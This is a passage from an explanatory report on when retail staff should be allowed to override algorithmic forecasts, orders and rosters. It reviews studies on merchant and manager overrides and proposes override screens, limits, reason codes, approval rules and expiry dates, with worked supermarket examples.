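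The merchants in the 2025 experiment were not selective either. Among established products, they changed the forecasts for 82% of high-margin items and 79% of low-margin ones. "Margin" here means an item's total gross margin in the previous year (units sold times profit per unit), so a cheap part that sells in large numbers can count as high-margin.

The benefits were far less evenly spread. Kesavan and colleagues divided the items into tenths by margin and estimated the effect of the merchants' changes in each:

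| Items, ranked by total margin | Effect of merchants' changes on profit | Share of the net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | Clear gain | 66% |
| Second tenth | Clear gain | 31% |
| Third tenth | Clear gain | 10% |
| Fourth to sixth tenths | No clear effect | 2% |
| Seventh to ninth tenths | Small losses | −10% |
| Bottom tenth | No clear effect | 1% |

If the chain had let merchants change only the top 30% of items, it would have made about 7% more from their changes than it did by letting them change everything. This figure somewhat overstates the advantage, because the best groups were chosen after the results were known. The larger benefit would be the time saved, since each merchant would have about 220 items to consider instead of the roughly 730 in the experiment.

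### When changing a forecast makes it more accurate

The same appendix sets out a condition for a forecast change to reduce error. The system's forecast misses demand by some amount, and the manager's change either offsets part of that miss or adds to it. If neither the forecast nor the change is too high or too low on average, then

error variance after the change = σ² + s² − 2rsσ

Here σ is the typical size of the system's error and s is the typical size of the manager's change, both measured as standard deviations. The correlation r shows how well the changes offset the errors. It is 1 if managers always change the forecast in the right direction and in proportion to the error, and 0 if their changes are unrelated to it. Changes make the forecast more accurate only if

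r > s / 2σ

Suppose the system is typically off by 6 units. Changes of about 3 units help if r is above 0.25, and changes of about 6 units help only if r is above 0.5. Changes of 12 units cannot help, however well informed the manager is. A manager can therefore know something useful and still make the forecast worse by changing it too much. For a given r, the best typical size is r × σ, and the benefit disappears at twice that size.

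The merchants in the experiment met the condition. Their changes added 2,361 to the error variance and removed 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770. On average, they changed the forecasts by about the right amount. By the same formula, making every change about an eighth smaller would have been ideal, but would have increased the reduction by only 2%.

Most of this skill showed up where the algorithm had little information. For growth-stage products, the merchants' changes cut the mean squared error (the average of the squared errors, which gives large errors extra weight) by 61%. For established products as a whole, the changes had almost no effect on the error. Yet they raised profits on established products with high margins, and on products from large suppliers, where the improvement in accuracy was too small to be statistically significant. A chain that used accuracy alone to decide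 which forecasts merchants could change would have blocked some profitable changes.

#### Small, large, upward and downward changes

Robert Fildes and colleagues analysed demand forecasts from four supply-chain companies in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009). According to Baek and colleagues' summary, small adjustments tended to make the forecasts less accurate, while larger ones tended to improve them.

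This seems to conflict with the formula, in which a larger change needs a higher r, but r probably differs between large and small changes. People tend to make a large change when they have a definite reason, such as a promotion missing from the system's data, and a small one when a figure just looks slightly off. Many companies let staff make small changes freely and restrict large ones. If Fildes and colleagues' results apply to them, this policy blocks many useful changes and allows the harmful ones.

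*Forecast value added in demand planning* combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only slightly more than half of the items. Upward changes were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward changes, especially large ones, usually improved them. Planners who keep raising forecasts may be basing them on the sales they hope for.

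Turning this into a rule that staff may only cut orders would be a mistake. The six studies concern forecasts, and an extra unit often costs a shop much less than a lost sale. In Choi and colleagues' study, the harmful overrides were the downward ones for independent stores.

#### Uncertain demand and long horizons

Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, studied demand forecasts for about 1,888 products that a multinational consumer-goods company supplied to a large Chinese online retailer. They compared full automation, human intervention at the main stages of the forecast, and human involvement in every step. Human involvement helped most with long-term forecasts when uncertainty was low, and was least likely to help with short-term, highly uncertain forecasts.

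Choi and colleagues, by contrast, found that managers added value when demand was more volatile. But they looked at whether a store should stock a part at all, while Revilla and colleagues looked at the accuracy of demand forecasts, using products matched on characteristics such as price and turnover. A manager may be able to tell that a volatile part will sell eventually without being able to say how many will sell next week.

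Volatility leaves more error for staff to correct, but whether they know how to correct it depends on the cause. If sales of a product jump whenever one large customer runs a promotion, a planner who talks to that customer can see the jumps coming. If sales jump because thousands of shoppers make up their minds separately, the planner has no more information than the system.

Theory supports the emphasis on what staff know. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, Chen, Hu and Li (2022) analysed a manager who sets an upper limit on an algorithm's decision. If the algorithm improves with more data and the manager's knowledge does not, the limit usually brings no benefit once data are plentiful. It can still help if the algorithm lacks information about the market, uses the wrong model of demand or learns from faulty data. In one example, a petrol station's software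 recommends $5.10 a gallon without data showing that the station around the corner charges $4.80.

### Wrong inputs in staff scheduling

Rosters depend heavily on facts that the manager knows first, such as who is ill or can no longer work on Saturdays. A study in Kwon's *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (2024), written with Ananth Raman and Jorge Tamayo, examines how managers can increase labour productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules store staff. It treats overrides as a possible source of better rosters as well as a sign of resistance. The study began as Kwon, Raman and Tamayo's *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (2022).

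Store managers seem to override AI scheduling tools often. Indeavor's *AI Powered Analytics* cites a study of 99 million shifts in which managers changed the AI-generated schedule for 84%. Indeavor blames inaccurate inputs, but it has an interest in that explanation because it sells scheduling software on the promise of better data. Kwon, Moreno and Raman examine the problem directly in labour scheduling in *The Impact of Input Inaccuracy on Leveraging AI Tools* (2025).

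Inaccurate inputs could produce such a high rate. Suppose the system still lists Ana as available on Saturdays, although she has started an evening course. Each week it gives her a Saturday shift, and the manager swaps it with Ben's Friday shift. That is two overrides a week, or 104 a year, from one outdated record. All of them are corrective, and none would be necessary if the manager could update Ana's availability.

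The business should therefore separate permission to correct a fact from permission to change a decision. Correcting availability, skills or a stock count should be easy everywhere, even where the system decides everything else. Permission to change the roster can be more limited. If a business restricted roster changes before correcting errors in its input data, staff would have to follow rosters based on those errors.

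### People, language models and formulas in one task

Baek and colleagues also tested how much authority people should have when the system already includes a language model. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants managed stock in three simulations based on real demand data, using a different arrangement in each, in random order.

| Who made the orders | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
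| Person, after seeing the formula's order | 0.466 |
| Language model, after seeing the formula's order | 0.482 |
| The same model, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, after seeing the model's order and reasoning | 0.534 |

People improved on both the formula and the language model when they had the final say on each order. Those who could only give the model occasional guidance did no better than the model alone. People with the final say helped most when the model had misinterpreted the situation, for instance by failing to detect a lost shipment. Someone who checks in every four periods may notice such an error too late.

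The average could rise because weak participants copied the AI while strong ones ignored it, without anyone doing better than both the AI alone and their own unaided work. Nobody played the same simulation both with and without the AI, so Baek and colleagues could not directly count the participants who beat both, but they derived a minimum. Suppose the AI alone scores 50. If 70% of people with its help score above 55, and only 30% of comparable people without it do, then at least 40% must have needed the combination to score above 55. By this reasoning, at least 30% to 60% of participants across the three simulations did better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone.

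The results support human-led decisions for a few items that get someone's full attention. They are less informative about a store manager with hundreds of order lines. Participants also saw the true demand even when stock ran out, so they could learn from their mistakes more easily than a manager can. The model tested was Gemini 3 Flash, and newer models may leave people fewer errors to correct.

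### Sorting decisions into three groups

These findings suggest sorting decisions into three groups. In the automatic group, the system decides and staff can only correct facts. In the middle group, staff can change the recommendation within limits. In the human-led group, a person decides, using the system's figure as advice.

| | Automatic | Open to change within limits | Human-led |
|---|---|---|---|
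| Data history | At least a year of sales in similar conditions | Enough for a usable forecast | Little or none, or a change that makes past sales misleading |
| Stakes | A mistake costs little more than the time needed to check | A mistake is worth a few minutes' checking | A mistake is expensive or hard to reverse |
| Volatility | Low, or with causes that staff cannot see | Swings that staff can often see coming | Too early to estimate |
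| Private information | Rare | Frequent and specific | Most of what matters |

The cut-offs are judgments, and each business will need to adjust them. The sorting works as follows:

1. Group decisions by type of item, margin, age of product and type of store. A single item has too few overrides to judge.
2. For each group, list what staff could know that the system does not. If the fact can go into an existing field, let them enter it there.
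3. Check the data history. Where it is too short for a usable forecast, give a person the decision if the stakes are high. If they are low, use the history of a similar item and leave the decision open within limits.
4. Where the history is good, estimate what each kind of mistake costs and how long a check takes. Automate the group if checking costs more than it could plausibly save.
5. Use volatility to set the limits for the remaining groups, and open them wider only where staff have shown that they can predict the swings.
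6. Test the result by randomly withholding some overrides, and move the group if the test contradicts the initial choice.

The criteria can conflict. A best-selling part may have ten years of history and no obvious private information, which would normally put it in the automatic group. But the merchants in the 2025 experiment raised profits on this kind of item, so it belongs in the middle group until the business has tested it. The same uncertainty about a low-margin part isn't worth staff time.

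For the middle group, the limits should discourage both small and very large changes. A minimum size stops staff from tinkering out of habit. Staff should be able to ask for approval to exceed the maximum, because a large change may be based on the best information available.

Automatic decisions also need limits. Someone who knows the item can set the smallest and largest orders that would ever make sense, and the software can hold any order outside that range for a check. Like the limits in Chen and colleagues' analysis, these guard against faults such as bad data, so they should be wide enough that the system rarely reaches them.

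A business with enough data may be able to assess overrides individually instead of by group. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments on price overrides at Zalando, an online fashion retailer whose algorithms set most prices. Overrides could reduce profit, especially those the researchers had predicted would do badly. A retailer could use such predictions to ask for a second opinion on the riskiest changes and accept the others.

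### Three items

Take a supermarket chain that has to decide who controls the orders for tinned tomatoes, barbecue charcoal and a new patio heater.

The tomatoes have sold steadily for three years, and the store makes 0.40 euros on each tin. Ordering one case of 12 too few loses at most 4.80 euros. Ordering one too many costs perhaps 0.50 euros, because the tins will sell later. If an override costs 2 euros in staff time, nearly half of all overrides would have to be corrective to break even, compared with about a fifth in Choi and colleagues' study. The chain automates these orders, but staff can still correct the stock count, and the software holds any order above ten cases.

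Charcoal has an equally long history, but the system's forecast of 40 bags a week is typically off by 20. Sales depend partly on local events that the store manager hears about but that are missing from the system's data. The chain checks its log and finds a correlation of 0.5 between past changes to the forecast and the errors they should have offset. Changes should therefore help most when their typical size is about 10 bags, and stop helping when it reaches about 20.

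The chain lets managers change the charcoal forecast within limits, but not the order itself, and each change lasts one week. The software accepts changes of 5 to 20 bags and rejects smaller ones. The formula describes typical changes, and a single festival could still sell 60 extra bags, so managers can make changes above 20 bags if they name the event and a regional planner approves.

The patio heater has no sales history. It costs the chain 120 euros, earns 60 euros of profit when it sells, and cannot go back to the supplier. Ordering 40 when customers want 25 leaves the chain with 1,800 euros of unsold heaters, while ordering 25 when customers want 40 loses it 900 euros of profit. The buyer may know how the supplier plans to advertise the heater and what competitors will charge, so the chain makes the order human-led.

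The system still suggests a quantity, based on the first weeks of similar products, and the log records it beside the buyer's figure. After the first season, the chain can compare the two and measure the system's errors. If the forecast has become usable, the heater moves to the middle group. It should not go straight to the automatic group, because its sales may still be growing, and merchants in both car-parts experiments improved on the system at that stage.

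## Designing the override step

A supermarket chain that lets managers change the charcoal forecast must decide what they see on the override screen, whether they think about the item before the system's figure appears, how far they can change that figure, what reason they give, who else has to agree and how long the change lasts. Small details can matter, as they did when Zara put last year's revenue score beside the current one.

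### What the manager sees

The simplest ordering screen shows the recommended quantity next to a box where the manager can type a different one. This layout does nothing to discourage managers from habitually averaging the recommendation with their own figure, whether or not they have information the system lacks. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025) calls this habit naive advice weighting.

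Suppose the system forecasts sales of 100 packs of burger buns, the manager expects 140, and the manager always gives their own forecast a weight of 0.3:

0.3 × 140 + 0.7 × 100 = 112

In a week with a local festival, the manager's 140 is the best forecast, so 112 is 28 packs short. In an ordinary week, the 140 is only a hunch and the best forecast is 100, so 112 is 12 packs too many. A manager who used 140 when they knew about a festival and 100 otherwise would use the best forecast in both weeks.

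Choosing a better fixed weight doesn't solve this. If three weeks in ten have a festival, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 22 packs when using 100 every week and 33 when using 140. The best fixed weight, 0.3, lowers it to 18. Averaging beats both forecasts, which may be why people keep doing it, but it removes less than a fifth of the system's error.

In their first experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people online to predict demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended towards naive advice weighting, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which inputs the algorithm considered, and error fell by 25%. This helped even when participants didn't know how the algorithm used those inputs. In a third, the researchers steered participants away from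 weighting and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, and error fell by 34%.

An ordering screen can show managers two lines of text, one listing what the forecast includes, such as past sales, promotions and public holidays, and the other listing what it leaves out, such as local events and roadworks. A manager about to add a case for Christmas would then see that the forecast already accounts for it. The lists must match the data the forecast used that day. If the promotions file failed to load overnight but the screen still lists promotions as included, managers will skip changes they ought to make.

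The question on the screen matters too. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) compared two ways of asking for a person's judgment as an input to an algorithm. One asks for the person's own forecast. The other asks how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information the person has but the algorithm doesn't use. Using simplified models, they proved that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions, because people's answers contain random error.

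Asking managers for an adjustment to the system's forecast can produce a more accurate total than asking them for the total itself. A manager who gives a total for a festival week has to estimate both a normal week's sales and the festival's effect. If those estimates are typically off by 15 and 10 packs, and the errors are unrelated, the total is typically off by √(15² + 10²), or about 18 packs. If the manager enters only the festival's effect, and the system's estimate of a normal week is typically off by 6 packs, the total is typically off by √(6² + 10²), or about 12. Asking for an adjustment also gives a manager with no special knowledge an obvious answer, zero.

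### When explanations help

Explanations have a poor record of helping staff see when a recommendation is wrong, though many designers would add them. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations improved it no further. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed experiments on explanations and other measures. Seven interventions helped people tell good advice from bad, five made them worse at it and six had no clear effect.

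Explanations tend to increase over-reliance when they justify a recommendation without giving the reader a way to test it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested AI suggestions in decisions about tutoring. Showing participants the AI's written reasoning made them more likely to err when the AI was wrong, while highlighting the relevant parts of the text had no significant effect. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), people predicted sale prices. A standard explanation, which breaks a prediction down into the contribution of each input, moved their answers closer to the AI's, but an explanation designed to show information missing from people's own decisions did not.

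Agreement between parts of a system can persuade people in the same way. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, seeing separate verdicts from the photographs and the technical details made people more likely to accept the advice only when the verdicts agreed, even though the advice was no more accurate in those cases. Conflicting verdicts could have prompted a closer look, but they didn't change people's decisions. The researchers suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining what a conflict means for the system's reliability.

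Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the recommendation easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations helped only if checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A manager can check "15 on the shelf, 12 on the way" by looking at the shelf, but would have to make their own forecast to verify "Demand is rising".

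Leaving part of the work to the reader may also help. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar, all with suggested solutions. Partial explanations reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. But *AI Watchdog* reports that partial solutions worked better than no explanation and less well than complete ones. This result fits the rule about easy checking, because a reader can quickly add up the distances on a complete path. The subtraction for an order is short enough to show in full.

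The best field evidence on what people should look for comes from the experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loans better together than either did alone. According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied how much information the decision required and whether evaluators saw the algorithm's rationale, across four sets of conditions. The combination did best under all four, so the gain did not depend on showing the rationale. The gain grew significantly when evaluators overrode the algorithm because they noticed that it contradicted itself.

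An ordering screen can show such contradictions prominently, for example by moving a popular item with stock on record but no recent sales to the top of the list. Jovchevski and colleagues propose a similar tool called a defeater, along with "reflection machines" that prompt people to think again. Their case for both is philosophical, so the loan experiment is the stronger reason to try this kind of display.

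### Whether managers decide first

A screen can also hold back the recommendation until the manager has thought about the item. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, which is any step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person reason. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

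In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion. They showed online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button, make an initial choice, or wait 30 seconds before seeing them. The table shows how well the 199 people in the analysis picked the ingredient to remove.

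| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| How complex the system seemed (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing designs cut harmful acceptances but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Judging from the averages, accuracy on the meals where the AI was right fell from about 72% to about 67%. That drop could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if people who form their own view first resist good advice as well as bad.

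Overriding sound recommendations would be a bigger problem in a shop, where the system is right more often. If it were right nine times in ten and the same effects held, forcing would lead staff to correct about 1.9 more wrong recommendations per hundred, but also to override about 4.5 more sound ones. Even before counting staff time, forcing would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation did at least 2.4 times as much harm as overriding a sound one.

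Hypothesis-driven support, which helps people test their own ideas against the evidence instead of giving them an answer, takes considerably longer than ordinary recommendations. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk, 2026), decisions took an average of 48.5 seconds with hypothesis-driven support and 28.9 seconds with recommendations, and accuracy did not differ significantly. Recommendations made people more inclined to say yes than a control group, but no better at telling the cases apart. Hypothesis-driven support avoided that bias, but at 20 extra seconds a line, a manager with 180 order lines would need almost another hour. Managers in the Chinese convenience stores spent a total of 45 minutes a day on ordering.

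Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between their three forcing designs. This doesn't prove that the designs work equally well, but it is a reason to try the button first, since it takes one second and the enforced wait takes 30.

#### Who benefits

In Buçinca and colleagues' study, participants found the forcing designs more complex than the plain ones, and on meals where the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefits also varied with "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Forcing reduced the share following a wrong suggestion from 77% to 57% among participants who enjoyed it more, and from 50% to 37% among the rest, though the second drop was not statistically significant. The first group gained more from the forcing designs but still liked them less than the plain ones.

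Newer results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. This was clearest among participants with a low need for cognition.

Adapting the design to the person may help. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment with a pharmaceutical company's sales force, in which Krakowski and colleagues (2025) matched work procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives to salespeople's cognitive styles. Performance improved with the match, but salespeople who used AI without it could do worse than before. A retailer probably won't test every manager's cognitive style, but it could let managers choose between using a button and deciding before they see the recommendation.

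#### Saving it for the right cases

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) apply the same idea to advice, using an algorithm that advises a person only when the advice is likely to help. People responded more to advice when they received it rarely.

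McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, asked people to make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions and randomly varied the algorithm that advised them. People did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that they follow advice selectively, so that it influenced them only where they were unsure. They outperformed both unaided people and the best algorithm alone. Recommendations optimised as if the company would carry them out directly were less useful. A designer therefore needs to know where people go wrong as well as what the right answers are.

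Ordering software must provide a figure for every line because the supplier needs one, but it can submit routine lines automatically and send only a few to the manager for review. Good candidates for review are lines where the system's forecast is uncertain, a mistake would be expensive, and managers often know something useful. Reviewing five such lines a day, at 20 extra seconds each, adds less than two minutes.

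### How far managers can move the figure

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey followed their 2015 work on algorithm aversion with experiments, published in 2018, which found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* lists extra control among the known remedies for algorithm aversion, alongside well-timed transparency and better interfaces.

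This seems to conflict with the evidence that small changes to a forecast tend to make it less accurate. Whether to allow them depends on what staff would otherwise do. Suppose planners are free to ignore the system. Its forecasts are typically off by 10 units and theirs by 20, and they ignore it 40% of the time, so the average error is 14. If permission to adjust the forecast slightly halves how often they ignore it, but the tinkering raises the error of the forecasts they use from 10 to 11, the average error is

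0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 20 = 12.8

Letting staff make small adjustments is worthwhile when they could otherwise ignore the system. But where the system's order goes to the supplier unless someone stops it, staff can't ignore the system, and their adjustments only raise the error from 10 to 11. Small adjustments therefore make most sense during a trial, or with franchisees who can refuse the system. A chain whose stores have to use the system can block such adjustments.

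Upper limits also have a drawback. If managers in the bun example can't move the forecast of 100 by more than 10 packs, the manager who averages enters 110 instead of 112, which saves two packs in an ordinary week. But a manager who has learned to use private information properly, and would have entered 140 for the festival, is now 30 packs short. Unless managers can get approval for larger changes, a limit does the most harm to the managers whose judgment the chain especially wants.

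Percentage limits also work badly on slow sellers. If a store sells eight jars of a sauce a week, a 10% limit allows a change of less than one jar, while the supplier ships in cases of 12. The limit should be a percentage or one case, whichever is larger. A change too small to add or remove a case has no effect on the order, and the screen should show this before the manager spends time justifying the change.

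Rosters need another kind of limit, because moving one shift can break a rest rule or leave a gap elsewhere. The system can offer several complete rosters that cost nearly the same and let the supervisor choose. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes the closest example, a tool built by Lian and colleagues (2025). Policymakers in San Francisco's school district used it to explore thousands of near-optimal sets of school start times, and the schedule they adopted saves $5 million a year. A supervisor who fills a roster every week would need far fewer options, perhaps three, than policymakers making one large decision with many parties to satisfy.

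### Asking for a reason

A reason code is a short category, such as "stock count wrong", that staff choose to record why they overrode the system. It helps the chain sort overrides later, and it also makes overriding slightly harder. Some companies ask for more than a code. Amazon, for example, has rules that require managers to justify overrides.

Making overrides harder can stop useful changes as well as harmful ones. The online workers who had to type a correct value whenever they rejected an emissions figure let more wrong figures through. A compulsory text box on an ordering screen could have the same effect, because accepting still takes one tap. A code that requires a specific fact should be more selective, because a manager who knows about Saturday's sports day can enter it in five seconds, while a manager with only a hunch has nothing to enter.

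That manager can still choose "local event" and invent one. The list should therefore include "my own judgment", so that people can record a hunch honestly. Without it, hunches end up under the other codes, and nobody can tell how useful the genuine local knowledge was.

People in a hurry may also choose whichever code is listed first. The chain can test this by using a different order in half its stores. If "stock count wrong" accounts for 40% of overrides when listed first and 15% when listed last, many managers are choosing it because of its position.

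#### What hospitals have learned about friction

Hospitals have the longest experience with software that interrupts decisions. When a doctor prescribes a drug that may interact with another, the software shows a warning that the doctor has to dismiss before continuing. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles that people give language models in decisions, cites evidence that forcing steps can make automation bias worse. It also mentions alert fatigue, in which physicians see so many warnings that they stop paying attention to them.

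A stop that nobody can click past keeps users from dismissing a warning unread, but it can also cause dangerous delays. Researchers who tested such a stop on prescriptions ended their trial early because it delayed patients' treatment.

Fatigue probably affects ordering too. If every change brings up a confirmation box, users will soon tap through it as automatically as they tap "approve", so the chain should reserve it for changes that are unusually large or expensive.

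The danger of delay applies less directly to stores. If a doctor can't get past the stop, the patient goes without the drug, whereas if a store manager can't, the system's order stands and the store still receives something. Delay matters more when the system's recommendation is useless. If it recommends no milk because the stock record is wrong, or lists someone who is ill for the 6 a.m. shift, a manager who can't override it has an empty shelf or a closed till. Corrections of fact and urgent staffing changes therefore need an override that takes effect immediately and leaves a record for later review.

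### Who approves

A second person improves the decision only if they know something the manager doesn't. A regional planner can see how similar events affected other stores and whether the warehouse has enough stock. An area manager who sees the same screen as the store manager will mostly add delay.

Delay can cancel out the benefit of good judgment. Suppose managers make 20 requests a week for changes above the limit. Twelve are sound and earn 200 euros each, while eight are mistakes that cost 80 euros each. If all of them go through, the chain gains

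12 × 200 − 8 × 80 = 1,760 euros

A planner who rejects three-quarters of the mistaken requests and a tenth of the sound ones raises this to 2,000 euros, or 1,950 after paying 50 euros for the planner's time. But if one approval in ten arrives after the supplier's deadline, the chain gets 1,800 euros, or 1,750 after paying for the planner's time, which is slightly less than it would have got without the planner.

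The software therefore needs a rule for requests that are still waiting at the deadline. A reasonable compromise is to apply the largest change the manager could have made alone. Sending the original recommendation would ignore what the manager knows, and sending the full request would make the limit meaningless.

The results for pairs in Skitka's flight experiment suggest that a second signature may also add no real check. A planner who sees "manager requests 140, approve?" has little reason to say no. The screen could show the planner the system's forecast and the manager's reason, ask for the planner's own adjustment, and only then show the manager's. Requests above the limit should be rare enough that the extra time is acceptable.

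### When the override expires

Changes to a forecast need an end date, and how soon it should come depends on whether the product keeps.

Suppose a manager adds 20 units to a weekly forecast for a festival and forgets to remove them until six weeks later. For charcoal, the system subtracts the bags already in the store before it orders more, so the store carries the same 20 extra bags throughout. If holding a bag costs 0.05 euros a week, the mistake costs 6 euros. For strawberries at 1.50 euros a punnet, the store throws away 20 punnets every week and loses 180 euros over the six weeks. Overrides for fresh food therefore need to expire much sooner than overrides for goods that keep.

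An adjustment can also become wrong once the system's forecast accounts for the reason behind it. Suppose a manager adds 20 bottles of iced tea to a forecast of 40 at the start of a heatwave. Two weeks later, the forecast has risen to 55 because it now includes the higher sales, but the system still adds the manager's 20 and plans for 75, counting the heat twice. If the manager had fixed the forecast at 60 instead, it would stay at 60 even if the heat kept building.

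An adjustment is still better than a fixed figure for most changes, for the reasons Ibrahim and colleagues give, but it needs protection against double counting. The software can prompt the manager to confirm the adjustment again once the forecast has moved in the same direction by more than half the adjustment (here, 50 bottles). A fixed figure makes sense only when the manager knows the total, for example because one customer has ordered all of it.

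### A sample protocol for a grocery chain

The example override protocol below covers items whose forecasts managers may change within limits, in stores that send orders to suppliers at 4 p.m. Its thresholds are starting values chosen by judgment, and nobody has tested the protocol as a whole.

| Stage | Rule | Fault the rule may cause |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Show the subtraction behind the order, the date of the last stock count, and what the forecast includes and leaves out. Put lines with contradictory figures at the top. | Managers may assume that the remaining lines need no check. |
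| Deciding first | On five uncertain, high-cost lines a day, hide the forecast until the manager has entered an adjustment, which can be zero. | Managers may enter zero to get to the next screen. |
| Facts | Managers can correct stock counts and delivery records at any time. A correction of more than five cases needs a second count. | A manager who wants a bigger order can understate the stock. |
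| Size | Managers enter an adjustment to the forecast. Changes of up to 30% or one case, whichever is larger, take effect at once. | Managers may split one large change into several small ones, so the limit must apply to their total. |
| Reason | The manager picks one code and enters the fact it requires. | Managers may pick the code that needs the least typing. |
| Approval | A regional planner decides on larger changes by 3 p.m. After that, the software applies the largest change the manager could make alone. | Managers may ask for more than they need, expecting a cut. Planners may let difficult requests lapse. |
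| Expiry | Each change ends on the date set for its code. Extending it takes a new entry. | After a lasting change, such as a new school nearby, the forecast keeps falling back to its old level. |
| Emergencies | Managers can block unsafe or recalled products immediately. A planner reviews each case the next day. | Staff may use this route to avoid the limits. |

The reason codes are short enough to fit on one screen:

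| Reason code | Fact the manager enters | When the change ends |
|---|---|---|
| Stock count wrong | New count | At the next count |
| Delivery missing or damaged | Delivery number | When a replacement or refund arrives |
| Local event | Name and dates | The day after the event |
| Competitor opened, closed or changed prices | Name of the shop | After 14 days |
| No room or staff to unpack | Date affected | After one order |
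| Unsafe or recalled product | Batch number | When the quality team clears it |
| My own judgment | None | After one order, with a limit of one case |

Choosing "No room or staff to unpack" moves the delivery to another day but leaves the forecast as it is, because demand has not changed. Limiting "my own judgment" overrides to one case reduces the risk of allowing hunches, but it also gives managers a motive to label hunches as named events. Planners can discourage this by checking a few of the named events each week.

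In the burger bun example, the system forecasts sales of 100 packs for the weekend. It adds 10 packs of safety stock and subtracts the 20 in the store, so it recommends ordering 90, or nine cases of ten. The manager sees that the forecast includes promotions but not local events, and knows that a nearby school is holding its sports day on Saturday. The manager adds 40 packs to the forecast, picks "local event" and enters the school's name and the date.

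Because the change is above 30%, it goes to the planner, who checks how a similar event affected bun sales at another store and approves the change. The store orders 13 cases. If the planner hadn't answered by 3 p.m., the software would have added 30 packs to the forecast and ordered 12 cases, leaving the store 10 packs short of what the manager wanted, rather than 40 packs short. The adjustment ends on Sunday. If the manager has a feeling the following week that buns will sell well, giving "my own judgment" as the reason allows one extra case, and the chain risks throwing away ten packs.

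The chain can use these requests to adjust the 30% limit. If planners approve nearly every request between 30% and 50%, the limit is too low and wastes their time. If many changes are 29% or 30%, managers are probably trimming their figures to avoid the planner, and some stores are receiving less than their managers think they need.

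## Using recorded overrides to improve the system

If one manager picks "No room or staff to unpack" on a Saturday, that store probably had a busy day. If managers in 30 stores pick it every Saturday, the system is sending deliveries on the wrong day, and the chain is paying 30 people to correct the same fault each week. Fixing the system would save them that work and also help the stores whose managers never corrected it.

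### What repeated overrides reveal

Repeated overrides usually come from a missing cost, a missing input or a wrong constraint, and each leaves a different pattern in the log.

| Fault | Pattern | Example | Change to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing cost | Staff move quantities between days but keep the total about the same | Managers bring Saturday's cases forward to Thursday | Add the cost of unpacking on a busy day |
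| Missing input | Staff make the same change whenever a particular fact is true | Stores near a stadium order more drinks before home matches | Add the fixture list |
| Wrong constraint | Staff keep choosing something the system never recommends | Supervisors always add a second person to the returns desk on Mondays | Raise the minimum to two |

Getting from the log to a better model takes seven steps:

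1. Group the overrides by item, store, weekday and reason code, and look for groups where most changes go the same way. If managers cut 62 Saturday orders and raised 8, that is unlikely to be chance.
2. Keep the groups in which overrides raised profit, using the ledger or randomly withheld overrides. Staff can also repeat a mistake every week.
3. Look for a recorded fact that predicts when staff override and by how much. The comparison must include the recommendations they accepted.
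4. Ask several managers whether that fact is their reason.
5. Add it to the model as a cost, an input or a constraint.
6. Replay weeks that the analyst did not use to find the pattern, then try the new version in a random half of the stores.
7. Tell staff what has changed. If they keep making their old correction, they will count the same fact twice.

The third step can also show how large a missing cost is. Suppose managers bring a case forward from Saturday to Thursday if storing it for two extra days costs less than 0.60 euros, and leave it on Saturday if storage costs more. They are acting as if unpacking a case costs 0.60 euros more on Saturday than on Thursday. The chain can compare that figure with its wage costs before adding it to the system.

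### A rule learned from supermarket managers

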